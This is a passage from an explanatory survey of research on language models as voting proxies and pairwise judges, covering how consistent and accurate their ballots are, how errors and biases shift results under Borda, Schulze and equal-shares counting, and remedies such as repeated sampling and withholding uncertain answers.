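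About 2% to 5% of triples were circular. Llama-3-8B had the fewest circular triples in every dataset, but Qwen2.5-7B produced the most similar rankings across two runs. For families seeking housing, ζ was 0.87 for Llama and 0.79 for Qwen, and the two runs agreed on 94% of pairs for Llama and 96.5% for Qwen. Qwen's lead in stability was negligible for young people and for emergency patients. The two runs used different samples of pairs, so their disagreement reflects missing comparisons as well as random error.

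Pokharel and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that circular answers and unstable rankings can each occur without the other. In the first, the errors are random: the method picks a random ranking on each run and answers every pair accordingly. It never produces a circle, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated. In the second, the errors are systematic, and the method could give the same circular answers every time and always return the same final ranking.

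Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four models to compare summaries of 30 articles, each summarized by the same eight AI systems. They queried each pair of summaries three times. They then ranked the systems from each model's judgments in two ways, first by counting pairwise wins, as in Borda, and then by the Schulze method. The table shows the results for coherence. Its last two columns show, for each method in that order, how many of the 28 pairs of systems the model's ranking put in the same order as human ratings did.

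| Judge | Circular triples | Articles with a circle | Pairs correct, counting wins | Pairs correct, Schulze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 24 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 23 | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 15 | 15 |

The circular triples were concentrated in a few articles. For one article, 17 of Mistral's 56 triples were circular, more than the 14 expected from coin tosses. Between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one circular triple, depending on the judge and which of the four criteria was used.

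### Whether fewer circles mean more accurate rankings

Mistral had the most circles and by far the least accurate ranking, so a high count can be a sign of an inaccurate ranking. Among the other three judges, the number of circles did not predict accuracy. Llama had the fewest circles but was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o-mini and Qwen when Gupta and Kumar counted wins. Under Schulze, all three were equally accurate. These differences were only one or two pairs, so they could easily be chance.

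Removing circles did not reliably help either. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest answers needed to remove every circle, and the resulting ranking was exactly as accurate as Schulze's for every judge. Yu and colleagues removed intransitive examples from the data they used to train a judge. Their measure of non-transitivity dropped from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

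Pokharel and colleagues found a close link between circles and accuracy in simulated data. A single setting controlled all the simulated errors, which were independent and most frequent between neighbouring options, so it determined both the number of circles and the accuracy. Real judges can also err by consistently applying the wrong standard. A proxy that ranked every proposal by cost would produce no circles, but it would misrepresent a voter who cared only about fairness.

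### Circles among options of similar quality

A strong judge gives circular answers more often when the options are close in quality. Xu and colleagues chose sets of three AI systems with large or small differences in quality. GPT-4-Turbo gave circular answers for 4.0% of instructions when all three systems differed clearly and for 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave circular answers for 21% to 23% of instructions in every set. This is close to the 25% expected from coin tosses, which suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo could hardly tell the systems' answers apart.

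Gupta and Kumar's results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The summaries were about equally fluent, and three of the four judges produced more circular triples when judging fluency than when judging coherence.

Order effects cause many but not all of the circles. With GPT-4-Turbo, Xu and colleagues still found circles among instructions where switching the order of the options changed no preference. These circles are more likely to be systematic, in which case asking again would not remove them. The judge may be using different standards for different pairs, such as accuracy for one and style for another.

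Circles in individual answers can disappear when a count combines many answers. Xu and colleagues found no circles among 20 systems after averaging over all instructions and both orders, but a few appeared when they used a single call with a random order. In an election, combining many voters would have a similar effect on circles that arise independently in different proxies, but it would not remove systematic circles shared by proxies built on the same model.

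### Why the form of the question matters

A model asked for a full ranking has to put B above C or C above B even if it can barely separate them, and the resulting ballot looks as definite as any other. Asking about each pair separately can reveal the uncertainty, but the answers may not fit any ranking. They may form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) or change with the order of the options in the question.

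In the five-option example, no ranked ballot matches all ten pairwise answers. The closest is A>B>C>D>E, which reverses only the proxy's preference for D over A. All three counting rules can still use the pairwise answers directly. Under Borda, an option gets one point for each pairwise win, so A and B get 3 points each, C and D get 2 each, and E gets 0. The closest ranked ballot would give them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

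The form also affects how many pairs one error changes. Misplacing one option in a ranking can reverse several pairs, while an error in a separate answer affects only one. Suppose an option should come first among five, and each of its four comparisons is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the option's score on one ballot has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If all four comparisons are always wrong together, the standard deviation is 1.2. Both cases have the same expected score, 3.6, and the same expected margin for each pair, but Borda totals vary more in the second case.

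Smaller changes to the question can also affect consistency. Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties increased both order effects and circles. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering reduced order effects but produced more circles, while a checklist of criteria slightly reduced circles. Pokharel and colleagues, however, got more consistent answers when they asked for a short explanation. Their models sometimes gave one decision and then gave reasons for the opposite one, so the researchers used a second model to work out which decision was meant, which could introduce further errors.

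None of these studies asked one model for both full rankings and pairwise answers about the same options, so they don't show which form has less random error.

### How closely the errors resemble Mallows noise

Mallows noise flips neighbouring options most often. GPT-4-Turbo roughly fits this pattern, because its preferences were steadier when the quality gap between options was larger. Plackett–Luce noise would also fit, although its flip rate depends on the difference in utility between two options instead of the number of places between them in the ranking. GPT-3.5-Turbo fits neither model well, since its circular preferences were about equally common whatever the quality gap.

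The average agreement that Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos report doesn't show whether errors are concentrated among options ranked close together or spread evenly across all pairs. Under Mallows noise with a φ of about 0.126, two runs would disagree on 20% of neighbouring pairs and 5% of pairs two places apart, and they would agree on 90.3% of all pairs. Overall agreement would be almost the same if every pair had a 5% chance of being wrong. In Election 1, however, equal error rates would leave A as the expected winner, while the Mallows noise would put A and B almost level. Operators therefore need agreement rates broken down by how far apart the options are in the ranking.

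Pokharel and colleagues argue that errors in their triage data are not rarer for options that are further apart. In their simulated model, where errors become rarer with distance, the share of circular triples falls quickly as the list grows, but in the real data it stayed roughly constant. However, they varied the length of the real lists by drawing random subsets of the same cases. A random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the full list, so the expected share of circular triples is the same at every length, whatever the pattern of errors. The test therefore can't rule out errors that become rarer with distance.

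Other findings do conflict with a simple Mallows model. Some AI models favour the option that the prompt lists second, which a Mallows model doesn't allow for. Circles and disagreements also cluster in particular articles or questions, so a single φ for all of a model's answers would be too high for some and too low for others.

### Judging quality and standing in for a person

Most of these experiments ask a model to judge quality, while a proxy has to predict what one person wants. The judging experiments help identify faults that come from the model or the form of the question, such as order effects. They are a weaker guide to how often a proxy's ballot will change, because that depends on how close the options seem to the model given what the prompt says about the voter.

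The best evidence on proxies comes from survey questions. In Suchecki and Florès's experiment, GPT-5-mini's answers varied much less between runs than answers vary between real people with the same profile. The model's answers matched those of the individuals only weakly.

The profile explained 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers as in those of the real people, measured on the same scale. The model appeared to rely on a few profile details that suggested a typical answer. When Suchecki and Florès hid the most influential detail, the next most influential one became the main influence on 13 of 15 questions. A proxy that works this way can return the same ballot in nearly every run and still misrepresent a voter whose views are unusual for their profile.

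## Comparisons of AI ballots with the ballots of real people

Repeated queries show how consistently a proxy votes, but researchers need the person's own ballot to check whether the proxy votes as that person would. They usually start with a vote whose participants also answered questions about themselves. For each voter, they put the person's answers into a prompt and ask the model to fill in the ballot that voter received.

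Proxy ballots can be compared with human ballots in two ways. Individual agreement is how closely each proxy's ballot matches its own voter's. Collective agreement is how closely the result from all the proxy ballots matches the result from all the human ballots.

Human ballots are an imperfect standard because people also change their answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which proxies scored 72% for accuracy. That was 88% of what people scored when they answered the same questions again, which implies that people scored about 82% against their own earlier answers.

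### Votes on city projects and US presidents

In the largest comparison, *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026) built proxies for voters in three US presidential elections and in City Idea, a participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in February 2026. Aarau residents decided in 2023 how to spend 50,000 francs on proposals such as a public herb garden and a water playground. Each voter divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects. An earlier survey had asked residents about five invented projects.

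| Vote | Options | Voters with proxies | Individual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Idea, actual vote | 33 | 505 | 5.68% |
| City Idea, survey | 5 | 3,314 | 28.0% |
| US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 | 2 | about 17,000 | 84.5% |

These figures are averages over older language models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama3-8B and, in the Aarau votes, DeepSeek R1. A small neural network trained on the same personal data did 1.7% better on individual ballots.

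Part of the drop from 84.5% to 5.68% comes from how the score is calculated. Majumdar and colleagues turn each ballot into a list of pairwise preferences, leave out ties, and calculate the share of the voter's preferences that also appear on the proxy's ballot. If a voter and a proxy each approve three of 33 projects, the voter's ballot contains 90 preferences, one for each approved project over each of the other 30. The score is 31% if they have one project in common, because the proxy's ballot repeats 28 of the 90 preferences, and zero if they have none.

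If the score is the share of the voter's preferences that the proxy repeats, random guessing would score about 8.5% when both ballots name three of 33 projects and 3% when both name one. With five projects, it would score 20% for one choice and 30% for two approvals, and with two candidates, 50%. So the Aarau proxies may have done little better than guessing, while the US proxies clearly did better than guessing. The US prompts stated each person's party and ideology, which strongly predict a choice between a Democrat and a Republican.

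In Aarau, the most useful information about a person was the kinds of projects they favoured. Leaving this out reduced agreement by 18.1%, compared with 3.5% for leaving out political interests.

The proxies also gave different answers on different kinds of ballot. Majumdar and colleagues compared single-choice, approval and points ballots, and found that GPT-4o mini's choices matched across formats 74.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% for people. They call this mismatch intransitivity, although it doesn't involve circular answers. The human figure is partly an artefact, because people filled in only the points ballot in the actual vote, and Majumdar and colleagues derived the other two from it.

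None of these comparisons separates random error from consistent error. According to their supplement, Majumdar and colleagues ran the models 20 times at each temperature setting between 0 and 0.4, but they report only averages. An agreement of 84.5% could mean that the proxies get the same 15.5% of voters wrong every time, or that every proxy errs in 15.5% of its runs. Two runs would give identical ballots in the first case and would agree for only about 74% of voters in the second.

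### Greedy selection and equal shares

Participatory budgeting selects a set of projects, so it needs a different kind of counting rule from an election with one winner. Greedy selection considers projects from most to least popular and funds each one that still fits the budget. The method of equal shares first divides the budget equally among the voters, who can pay only for projects they voted for. It also starts with the most popular project, but funds a project only if its supporters can cover the cost from their shares.

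Suppose 100 voters have 50,000 francs to spend, so each has a share of 500 francs. The costs below come from four projects in the Aarau survey, but the numbers of supporters are invented. The same 45 people support the last two projects.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Greedy selection | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike lanes | 40,000 | 55 | Funded | Not funded |
| Activities for the elderly | 10,000 | 50 | Funded | Funded |
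| School counselling | 15,000 | 45 | Not funded | Funded |
| Woodland litter bins | 5,000 | 45 | Not funded | Funded |

Greedy selection spends the whole budget on the first two projects. Under equal shares, the 55 supporters of bike lanes have only 27,500 francs between them, too little to fund the project. The 45 supporters of counselling have 22,500 francs, enough for both counselling and the bins.

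If proxy errors cut support for bike lanes from 55 to 44, greedy selection reaches the other three projects first and has too little money left for bike lanes, so three of its four decisions change. Equal shares still funds the same projects.

In the Aarau votes, AI ballots counted with equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, matched the human result with an average score of 69.9%, which was 31.6 points above greedy selection. Equal shares usually funds more projects, which alone raises the score. For example, two random sets of six winners out of 33 would match on about 15% of pairs, and two random sets of 16 on about 26%. When Majumdar and colleagues kept only as many equal-shares winners as greedy selection had, the advantage shrank to 22.8 points.

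They attribute the stability to cheap projects, which need few supporters and so keep winning despite many changes to the ballots. The results were similarly stable when real voters were removed. With a random half of the voters missing, an average of 1.87 projects joined or left the list of winners under equal shares and 3.59 under greedy selection. With 80% missing, equal shares still kept 83.1% of its original winners. This score is not strictly comparable with the one for proxy ballots, but a fifth of the real ballots would apparently have predicted the result better than a complete set of proxy ballots.

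Proxies helped more when they stood in for likely abstainers. In one test, 126 of 252 voters counted as likely abstainers because of their low engagement. Proxies for 94 of them recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than proxies for 94 randomly chosen voters. This makes sense because the people who do vote can represent random absentees fairly well, but when a particular group stays away, its distinct preferences are missing from the vote.

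The study provides little direct evidence about Condorcet, Schulze or Borda. It uses Condorcet's pairwise comparisons to measure how similar two ballots or results are, not to choose winners. The stability of equal shares also doesn't apply to single-winner elections, because they have no equivalent of the cheap project that gets funded with modest support.

### An early experiment with ranked ballots

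*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared AI ballots with those of 180 students in Zurich, who had voted on how to spend an imaginary 60,000 francs on 24 city projects. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B each cast 180 ballots under the same instructions. The ranked ballot used a cut-off version of the Borda count. Voters listed their top five projects, which received five points down to one, and the other 19 received none. A full Borda count would give the first of 24 options 23 points.

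The main comparison used a simpler ballot on which everyone selected exactly five projects. Jaccard similarity measures individual agreement as the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one. Two ballots with two projects in common score 0.25, and pairs of random ballots average about 0.13. Kendall's τ measures collective agreement between the two overall rankings, and is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones.

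| Model and prompt | Individual agreement | Collective agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, no persona | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2, with persona | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4, no persona | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, with persona | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Each persona briefly described a student's home district, favourite type of project and concern about cost. With personas, GPT-4's ballots shared an average of just over two of five projects with the students' ballots, but its overall ranking put about 77% of pairs of projects in the same order as theirs. The personas also made GPT-4 favour the home district and preferred category too strongly, giving them more than the nearly half of votes that real students did. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the students were also thinking of other people's interests. Asking the models to reflect on their preferences before voting made almost no difference.

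LLaMA-2's votes depended heavily on the order in which the projects were listed. Reversing the list produced a collective ranking with a τ of −0.2 against the original comparison, a weak negative correlation. Reversal affected GPT-4 less, but renumbering the projects raised some of its lowest-ranked ones. Neither model simply chose the projects listed first. Because each ballot came with a plausible explanation, the problem was visible only in the totals.

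The students' collective rankings also varied less with the type of ballot than the models' did. The average τ between ballot types was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and about 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Ranked ballots agreed best with the other types when students filled them in and worst when LLaMA-2 did. Yang and colleagues suggest that proxies might do better distributing points than ranking options. An operator could then rank the options by points for a Schulze or Borda count, although ties would be common.

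Yang and colleagues' temperature test comes closest to measuring random error in ballots. Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the average difference between two ballots (one minus the Jaccard similarity) from 0.44 to 0.67, but agreement with the students' overall ranking fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. They describe this as a trade-off between diversity and accuracy, and consider 1.5 a reasonable balance.

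But the 0.39 figure is for GPT-4 without personas, when every proxy received the same description, so the variation among those ballots came from sampling noise rather than differences between students. Two runs shared roughly 3.6 of five projects at temperature 1.0 and 2.5 at temperature 1.5, yet the collective rankings at the two settings still had a τ above 0.8. Most of the noise cancelled out over 180 ballots. The remaining error was largely systematic, including a strong bias toward bicycle projects that the students did not share.

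### Proxies with detailed personal histories

A few lines about a person may be too little information. Peng and colleagues gave their proxies, called digital twins, a person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. They ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared the twins' answers with theirs on 164 outcomes. The accuracy score is 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the scale's range. For example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

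| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full history | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Almost all the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. The full history helped only weakly to tell people apart, and less so on political questions. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. Temperature 0 gave the highest correlation, 0.232, so random error explains at most a small part of the failure.

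Peng and colleagues identify five systematic distortions, two of which make voters look alike. The AI twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of twins built from demographics alone than to the real people's answers. The twins also had biases, such as greater trust in other people and in technology, and they were too rational and well informed.

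The remaining distortion is that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In an election, this could reduce the influence of other groups, as described earlier for proxies of unequal reliability.

Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation of 0.20 across people for one question at a time, while a ballot compares several options for one person, so the low figure does not mean that a twin would rank options badly. A proxy's rankings based only on how popular each proposal was might be tolerable for most voters, even though they would not reflect any differences between those voters.

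*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that language models matched 52% of individuals' answers to survey questions the models had not seen. Always giving the most common answer would have matched 47%, and a statistical model trained on the same population matched 58%. On one question, about sovereignty, the language models averaged 23% and the statistical model 56%.

### Policy choices in Brazil

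Training a model on real choices may help. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* used 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, made by 267 Brazilians during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned each model (adjusted some of its internal weights) on the choices of half the participants, then used it to predict the other half's choices from their demographics and political orientation.

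*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports how accurately models predicted which of two proposals a person would choose. LLaMA-2 7B was right 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, and Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B just over 69%. Guessing would score 50%. The models usually beat a rule that assumes people always choose proposals from the candidate on their side. When both proposals came from the same candidate, where this rule cannot help, the models still predicted 65% to 77% of choices correctly.

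This is evidence that the models had learned more than party loyalty. It is weaker evidence that they had learned about individuals, because the training data also showed which proposals were popular. The thesis does not compare the models with a rule that always picks the more popular proposal. All the models were more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants than for others.

Gudiño-Rosero measures the collective result by each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. If every voter had compared every pair consistently, this would equal the proposal's Borda total divided by the maximum possible. The win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. When the sample was 25% of participants,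 the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

So predicted ballots can add a lot to a very small sample of real ones. However, the measure covers all 67 proposals, so a high value does not guarantee that the same proposal comes first.

### Why collective agreement can exceed individual agreement

Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters prefer A to B, and every proxy is right 70% of the time. A gets an average of 540 votes, 420 from its own supporters and 120 from B's. The standard deviation is about 14.5, so A wins more than 99% of counts even though about 30% of the ballots are wrong. As shown earlier, equal error rates on both sides shrink the expected lead without reversing it, and the remaining lead here is large compared with the chance variation.

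For the same reason, better proxies don't always improve the result. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) points out that if each proxy casts the majority vote of several runs, a better estimate of the voter's preference changes the proxy's vote only if the estimate crosses 50%.

Collective agreement can also be high because the model can predict the group's preference, even if it can't predict each person's. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people prefer A and 400 prefer B. If all 1,000 proxies voted for A, 60% of the ballots would be right and so would the winner, but the count would show no support for B. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found something similar in the European Social Survey, where simulated national averages matched the real ones mainly because the prompt named the country. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*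 (2026) warns that matching a population's summary figures doesn't guarantee matching the differences between people.

A model can predict a collective ranking without simulating individual voters. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) reports a τ of 0.29 to 0.44 between real project rankings and those GPT-4o mini predicted this way. This range overlaps with the one for GPT-4 in the Zurich experiment, although the elections were different. A close match between collective rankings is therefore weak evidence that individual AI ballots represent the voters.

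### When errors point the same way

If the 300 wrong ballots in the example all belonged to supporters of A, individual accuracy would still be 70%, but A would get only 300 votes and lose heavily.

Errors that models share have a similar effect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined the answers of nine language models to questions with known answers. The majority was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the shortfall. Proxies built on a single model could well share more of their errors.

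The digital twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations on average. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking only ten people would be expected to give an error of about this size, although the studies used far more twins than that.

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, a language model and the Expert model recommended the same party to just under 70% of voters in Germany. Their disagreements did not cancel out, because the language model recommended the AfD to 29% of the sample and the Expert model to 20%. Only 15% reported having voted for the party. The models were recommending parties rather than predicting votes, but proxies with the same tendency would add thousands of votes to one party in a large election.

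### Why the counting rule affects the comparison

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that representatives are adequate if substituting them for people leaves the expected payoffs from the final decision unchanged, even if they don't copy everything those people would say or do. This standard is weaker than requiring each representative to match the person it represents, and it is sensible when a person's wording or style doesn't affect the decision.

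Whether proxies meet this standard depends on the voting method. In Election 1, for example, 55 voters rank A>B>C and 45 rank B>C>A, so Condorcet and Schulze elect A, while Borda elects B. Suppose all the proxies return the same ballot.

| Ballot from every proxy | Pairs correct on average | Condorcet and Schulze | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| A>B>C | 70% | A, as with the true ballots | A instead of B |
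| B>A>C | 67% | B instead of A | B, as with the true ballots |

Individual agreement is almost the same in both rows, yet each set of proxies produces the right winner under only one of the two kinds of counting. Jarrett and colleagues account for this by scoring representatives on their worst case across a class of procedures. If that class included both Schulze and Borda, neither set would pass.

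## Tests of repeated sampling and averaging as remedies

The obvious remedy for random error is to run each proxy several times. The operator must then combine each voter's ballots before the count, and the two ways of doing this can elect different winners. One is to settle each pair of options by a majority of the voter's runs. If a proxy ranks A above B in four runs out of five, its voter contributes one full vote to A. The other is to average the runs, so that the same voter contributes 0.8 of a vote to A and 0.2 to B.

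### Majorities and averages in Election 1

In Election 1, 55 voters rank A>B>C and 45 rank B>C>A. With Mallows noise at φ = 0.25, B is the expected winner if each voter's proxy is run once. Proxies for A's supporters order A and B correctly in 80% of single runs, while the majority of five runs is correct 94% of the time. Proxies for B's supporters wrongly put A above B in 8.6% of single runs and 0.6% of five-run majorities.

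| Runs per voter | A's expected votes, majority of each voter's runs | A's expected votes, average of each voter's runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| 3 | 50.2 | 47.9 |
| 5 | 52.1 | 47.9 |
| 11 | 54.4 | 47.9 |

Taking the majority result of five runs restores A's lead, by about 52 votes to 48. A then beats B in 81% of counts and ties in 10%. With averaging, A's expected support stays at 47.9 however many runs the operator adds, because the average of many runs has the same expected value as one run. Averaging only reduces the scatter around that value, so averaging five runs raises the chance that B wrongly beats A from 68% to about 90%.

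Averaging fails here because it keeps the difference in how much each camp's supporters move the margin. Each supporter of A adds an average of 0.6 to A's margin over B, while each supporter of B subtracts 0.83. Taking the majority vote across each supporter's runs moves both figures towards a full vote, and with enough runs the count returns to 55 against 45.

Averaging suits Borda better, because Borda adds up points and has no threshold for the noise to cross. With three options, Mallows noise shrinks all expected differences in Borda points by the same factor, so the expected totals keep the true order, and averaging reduces the scatter around them. Averaging also gives a usable result when three runs return A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. The voter's pairwise majorities then form a cycle that no ranked ballot can match, but the average gives each option one point.

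With four or more options, averaging can still produce the wrong Borda winner when the totals are very close. In the earlier example with 51 voters ranking A>B>C>D and 49 ranking C>B>A>D, averaging would settle on B, although A leads on the true ballots. If the operator instead gives each option a point for every other option it beats in a majority of a voter's runs, seven runs per voter, but not five, are enough to put A back in front, with 200.3 expected points to B's 199.8.

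### How much repetition can achieve

Majorities help only if the proxy gets a pair right in more than half of its runs. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, gives a sufficient number of runs. If each run is right with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability at most δ once the number of runs K satisfies

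K ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²)

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.01, this gives 58 runs. For p = 0.8, it gives 26, though an exact calculation shows that 13 are enough.

The formula assumes independent runs. Mouzouni notes that changes to the model during data collection, or the way a server batches requests, can make runs resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between runs, K runs are equivalent to only about K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, five runs are equivalent to about 2.8 independent runs, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than five independent ones.

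A proxy's accuracy in single runs doesn't show how much repetition will help. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a less accurate model may have more of the randomness that majority voting across runs can remove. For example, if a proxy orders each pair correctly in 75% of runs, taking the majority of five runs raises its accuracy to about 90%, while a proxy that gets the same 80% of pairs right every time stays at 80%.

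Varying the prompt can sometimes make errors easier to remove through repeated sampling. In *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), reshuffling raised the accuracy of plurality voting over repeated calls by 21.1 percentage points for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on one task. Single calls were no more accurate than before, so the gain came from making the same errors recur less often across calls. Shuffling the options before each run could similarly reduce repeated errors in a proxy that favours whichever option the prompt lists first.

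Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether combining full rankings from repeated runs works better than combining single answers. They sampled eight responses to each question and compared a majority vote over single answers with Borda and other ranked methods. Average accuracy over six question-answering datasets rose from 62.5% with majority voting to 64.7% with Borda for LLaMA-3.2-3B, and from 60.1% to 64.7% for Qwen-2.5-3B. Asking for a ranking also changes the prompt, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gain. The questions had correct answers, and the experiment did not include Condorcet or Schulze.

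### One run against five in three US elections

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* contains the most direct test on proxies for real voters. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras used survey respondents who reported voting for one of the two main US presidential candidates: 3,793 in 2012, 1,978 in 2016 and 5,141 in 2020. Each prompt gave a respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose a candidate once or five times per respondent, at temperature 0.7.

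Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of respondents, depending on the election, and Llama for 84% to 90%. This left little random error for repetition to remove, at least with Claude. In 2020, about 85% of each model's votes matched the respondent's own, and the overall Democratic share was off by 3.1 points for Claude and 1.4 for Llama. But the errors for particular groups were much larger. The table shows the Democratic share from five-run majorities minus the share respondents reported, in percentage points.

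| Model and group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Claude, women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| Claude, at most high school | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
| Llama, men | −12.0 | −13.7 | −2.7 |
| Llama, at most high school | −11.0 | −16.2 | −6.3 |

Qi and colleagues found that using five runs instead of one did not significantly change the largest error among racial groups for either model in any election. In 2020, both models overstated the Democratic share among Native American respondents by more than 13 points, although that group had only 89 members.

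They also compared majorities with averages, for which they proved a lemma. Let θ be a group's true vote share, and let θ₁ to θ_K be the shares that K separate runs produce. The share from averaging then satisfies

|average of θ₁ … θ_K − θ| ≤ average of |θ₁ − θ|, …, |θ_K − θ|

Averaging repeated runs estimates a group's vote share at least as accurately as a typical single run. This follows from the triangle inequality. Averaging improves accuracy when the runs have errors in opposite directions, because these partly cancel. Taking each proxy's majority choice across runs has no such guarantee. For example, if 60% of a group votes Democratic and each member's proxy chooses the Democrat in 60% of runs, averaging gives the correct share of 60%, but taking majorities gives 100%.

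The two methods gave almost the same results. For Claude, they differed by at most 1.5 points in any group. For Llama, the largest group error changed by at most 1.4 points, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. When a model was wrong about a voter, it was usually wrong in most runs, so the voter's average was already close to 0 or 1.

The lemma favours averages, whereas in Election 1 majorities recover the true result and averages do not. This is because a 60–40 split between runs means different things in the two cases. In Election 1, the proxy's central ranking is correct and sampling adds random errors to it, so the majority is the better guess. In the lemma's example, the proxy can't tell which members of the group are Democrats, and its split matches the group's actual division. An operator can check which case applies by collecting some human ballots and comparing them with the proxies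 on pairs where the proxies split about 60–40. Majorities are better if nearly all the voters agree with their proxy's majority, and averages are better if only about 60% do.

Changing the information in the prompt had more effect than repetition. Leaving out gender reduced the largest error for either gender in 2020 by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama, and leaving out education reduced Claude's largest education error by 64%. But leaving out race increased the average error across racial groups by about 40% for both models. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community raised Claude's largest racial error in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

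It is easy to vote consistently between two candidates, because the ballot contains only one pair and ideology largely predicts the choice. A ranking of five options contains ten pairs. If each pair had an independent 87% chance of coming out the same in all five runs, roughly Llama's rate, the whole ranking would do so only about a quarter of the time. Pairs in a ranking are not independent, but a longer ballot still has more pairs that random error can change.

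Choosing among several parties is a harder test than a two-candidate race, but it still doesn't involve ranking them. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, researchers asked a language model a second time which party it would recommend to each of 6,022 respondents. The model gave the same answer for 85% of them, and the party totals were almost identical. So the individual changes cancelled out, but the bias towards some parties remained.

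### Withholding doubtful answers

Instead of forcing an answer from every proxy, an operator can leave out those that are too uncertain. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, do this for models that judge which of two texts is better. They present each pair in both orders, average the two probabilities, and accept the answer only if the average is far enough from 50%. To set the cut-off, they use pairs that people have already judged. For a target error rate α, they choose the loosest cut-off that satisfies

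errors among accepted answers + 1 ≤ α × number of accepted answers

For example, with α = 0.1 and 200 accepted answers, at most 19 can be wrong. The expected error rate among accepted answers on new pairs is then at most 10%, as long as the new pairs come from the same population as the old ones.

The drawback is that the method can withhold many answers. On the MT-Bench dataset, Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on 24.5% of pairs when it answered every pair. To meet the 10% target, the method withheld 46% of Llama's answers and 75% of those from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. On the easier RewardBench, it withheld only 6.5% of Llama's answers. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. An earlier method, *Trust or Escalate* (2024), passes doubtful pairs to another model instead of dropping them immediately.

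Withholding inconsistent answers can distort the count even when nearly all the accepted answers are correct, because voters whose preferences are harder to predict lose influence. Suppose the operator of Election 1 runs each proxy five times and accepts its answer on A against B only if all five runs agree. About 33% of the answers for A's supporters would be accepted, compared with 64% for B's supporters, who place the two options further apart. On average B would win by 28.8 votes to 18.0, although more than 99.9% of the accepted answers would be correct.

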